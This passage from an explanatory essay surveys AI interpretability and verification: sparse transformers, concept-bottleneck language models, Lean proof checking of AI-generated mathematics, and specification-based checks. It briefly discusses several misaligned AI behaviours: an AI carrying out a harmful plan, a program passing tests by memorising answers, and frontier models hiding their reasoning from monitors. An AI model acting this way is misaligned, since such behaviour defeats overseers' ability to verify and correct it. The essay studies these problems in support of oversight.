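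*Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (Wentworth, 2022) explains that small models of this kind look so much clearer because their parts have familiar labels. A textbook diagram might show that rain or a sprinkler makes a pavement wet, and that a wet pavement is slippery. The calculation never uses these words. If someone replaced them with random strings, the model would give the same results, but an outsider would have to work out what each part stood for, just as with a neuron. A label can also be wrong, as "groundwater" was for one tank in the river model. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* goes further, arguing that the difficulty of understanding these systems has little to do with deep learning.

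Byrnes thinks Wentworth's title is too strong. A method that solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters is easier to understand than one that needs 5,000, but the difference between a trillion and a quadrillion hardly matters. A useful test for any proposal to build a readable AI is to count the parts whose meaning nobody knows after training.

The other researcher replied that designers who understood the learning code could restrict what the system learns. They might find the smallest set of concepts a task requires and keep the AI from thinking about human psychology, or limit how many steps ahead it can plan. Byrnes answered that an algorithm able to learn how engines work can learn how people work in the same way. Nobody knows how many steps a dangerous plan needs, or whether that is more than a useful plan needs.

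Byrnes is also less worried about faults in individual parts than about a system in which every part works as intended. In the case he describes, the world model predicts, the planner plans, and the system carries out a plan to kill people. Labelling one module "planner" would not prevent that. An overseer would need to know which outcomes the system treats as desirable, and that information is in the learned content.

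Byrnes's objection counts strongly against the hope that a better design will make a general-purpose AI readable. It counts less against Segerie and Gédéon's proposal to keep the learned content itself in small labelled pieces, or Ruthenis's proposal to translate it afterwards. So far, the only evidence for these two proposals is a flower recogniser and an outline.

### Structure inside a language model

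Engineers have had more success with partial structure. One method leaves out most of a network's connections so that people can trace the rest. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on computer code while forcing most weights to be zero. They then looked for the smallest part of each model that could still do a given task.

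One task was to close quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The researchers found a few connections that detect the opening mark, record which kind it is and copy that information to the end of the text. The model could do the task with the rest of the network disabled, and it failed without these connections. For models of similar ability, the parts responsible for a task were roughly 16 times smaller in sparse networks than in ordinary ones.

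This kind of understanding can make a model more predictable. In one model, the part that tracked nested brackets averaged over the preceding text, so the researchers could predict that long inputs would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. They could not have predicted this from an accuracy score.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and they have proved hard to keep understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The largest commercial models are thousands of times bigger than that. A rule for closing quotation marks is also far simpler than whatever leads a model to flatter a user.

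A *concept bottleneck* requires less computation and gives more direct control. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues gave an existing language model a layer that scores named concepts, such as positive sentiment or the topic of a news story. Changing a score changes the text the model generates. A few named concepts can't hold all the information needed to write a sentence, so the layer also has unnamed values for the rest.

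If those unnamed values also encode sentiment, the model can keep writing positive reviews after someone turns the "positive" score down. The researchers therefore trained a second network to guess the named concepts from the unnamed values, and penalised the language model whenever the guesses were good. This penalty makes steering work better, but it discourages the overlap without ruling it out, and it covers only the named concepts.

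Guide Labs, an American start-up, has applied a similar idea on a larger scale. *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a language model with 8 billion parameters that passes its internal state through about 33,000 concepts named in advance and about 100,000 more that it finds during training. A separate channel carries the information that the concepts miss. Each concept contributes separately to the score of the next word, so an engineer can calculate its effect and strengthen or weaken it without retraining the model. The company reports benchmark results comparable to those of models trained on two to seven times as much data.

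According to Guide Labs, concepts supply more than 84% of the contribution to each prediction. That figure includes concepts found in training, whose meaning people have to work out afterwards. It is also weak evidence of control in rare cases, because a small contribution can decide between two words with nearly equal scores. If the model assigns a probability of 50.1% to "safe" and 49.9% to "unsafe", a tiny change can reverse its choice. An overseer who turns off a concept such as "instructions for making weapons" would still have to test whether the information reaches the output through the other channels.

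These models let people adjust some features of the text, such as its topic or tone, and trace some simple computations. Neither design guarantees that what the model writes is true, or that a plan it proposes is safe.

### Checking the answer instead of the author

For some tasks, structure in the output can guarantee correctness without requiring any particular structure in the network. Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author writes the numbers as 2a and 2b and shows that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). The kernel applies the same rules to a proof written by a neural network, so people can verify the proof without understanding how the network produced it.

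AI systems produced a lot of new mathematics in late 2026, much of it in a form that a computer can check. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, then withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. About 45% of the papers came with machine-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Readers have to find any mistakes in the other papers themselves.

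Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic puzzle 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that the result came with a proof checked in Lean and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The Lean check let people be sure of the result before anyone had a simpler proof. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question about the possible shapes of space. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that the main result is also proved in Lean.

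These are the strongest examples of systems whose output can be verified without inspecting the model. The models are among the most opaque systems people have built, but a reader doesn't have to trust them, only the Lean kernel, the basic rules of logic it applies, and the statement of the theorem. If someone has defined "sphere" or "smooth" wrongly in Lean, the kernel will check a proof of a different statement.

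The same problem is worse in software, where a specification can easily leave something out. Suppose a programmer asks an AI for code that sorts a list, along with a proof that the output is in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, since an empty list is in order. The programmer must also require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. Sorting needs only those two conditions, but a firewall or an operating system needs many more, and a missing one may be hard to notice.

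A checker can help with training as well as approval. ARIA argues that a proof kernel is much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests. If the tests use ten lists, a program can pass by storing the ten right answers and still fail on every other list, whereas a proof has to cover every possible list.

A checker enforces only the stated property, so correct output can still be harmful. A proof assistant's kernel would accept a valid proof that a widely used cipher is insecure, or that malware does exactly what its author intended.

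### Tasks with and without a checker

The table compares some tasks by how much of the result a program can check.

| Task | What a program can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | Every step of the proof | Whether the formal statement has the intended meaning |
| Write a firewall | Whether the code meets its specification | Whether the specification covers the attacks that matter |
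| Calculate an electrical impedance | Upper and lower bounds on the answer | Whether the model of the tissue is right |
| Fix ordinary software | Whether the code passes the tests | Everything the tests leave out |
| Forecast a river's flow | The forecast against the gauge, once the day has passed | Whether the model will hold up in new conditions |
| Give medical or legal advice | Small parts, such as whether a cited case exists | Whether the advice is true, complete and right for this person |
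| Plan a company's strategy | Arithmetic and legal deadlines | Almost everything else |

People use general-purpose AI for many tasks like those in the last two rows. A formal language would not solve the problem for these tasks, because the hard part is specifying what a good answer is. An AI agent that acts on its own may also do harm, such as by sending an email or moving money, before anyone can judge the result, whereas a mathematician can wait to use a proof until the kernel has accepted it.

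For such tasks, overseers can also read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. However, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what their written reasoning shows.

Another option is to separate the parts of a task that a program can check from the parts it can't. No program can certify that an AI has recommended the best treatment for a patient, but a hospital can have a simple program refuse any prescription above the maximum dose for the patient's weight, whichever AI or doctor wrote it. At a limit of 15 milligrams per kilogram, a child who weighs 20 kg can receive at most 300 mg at a time. Like Waymo's validator, this check depends on correct input. If someone has recorded the child's weight as 200 kg, the program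 will allow 3,000 mg.
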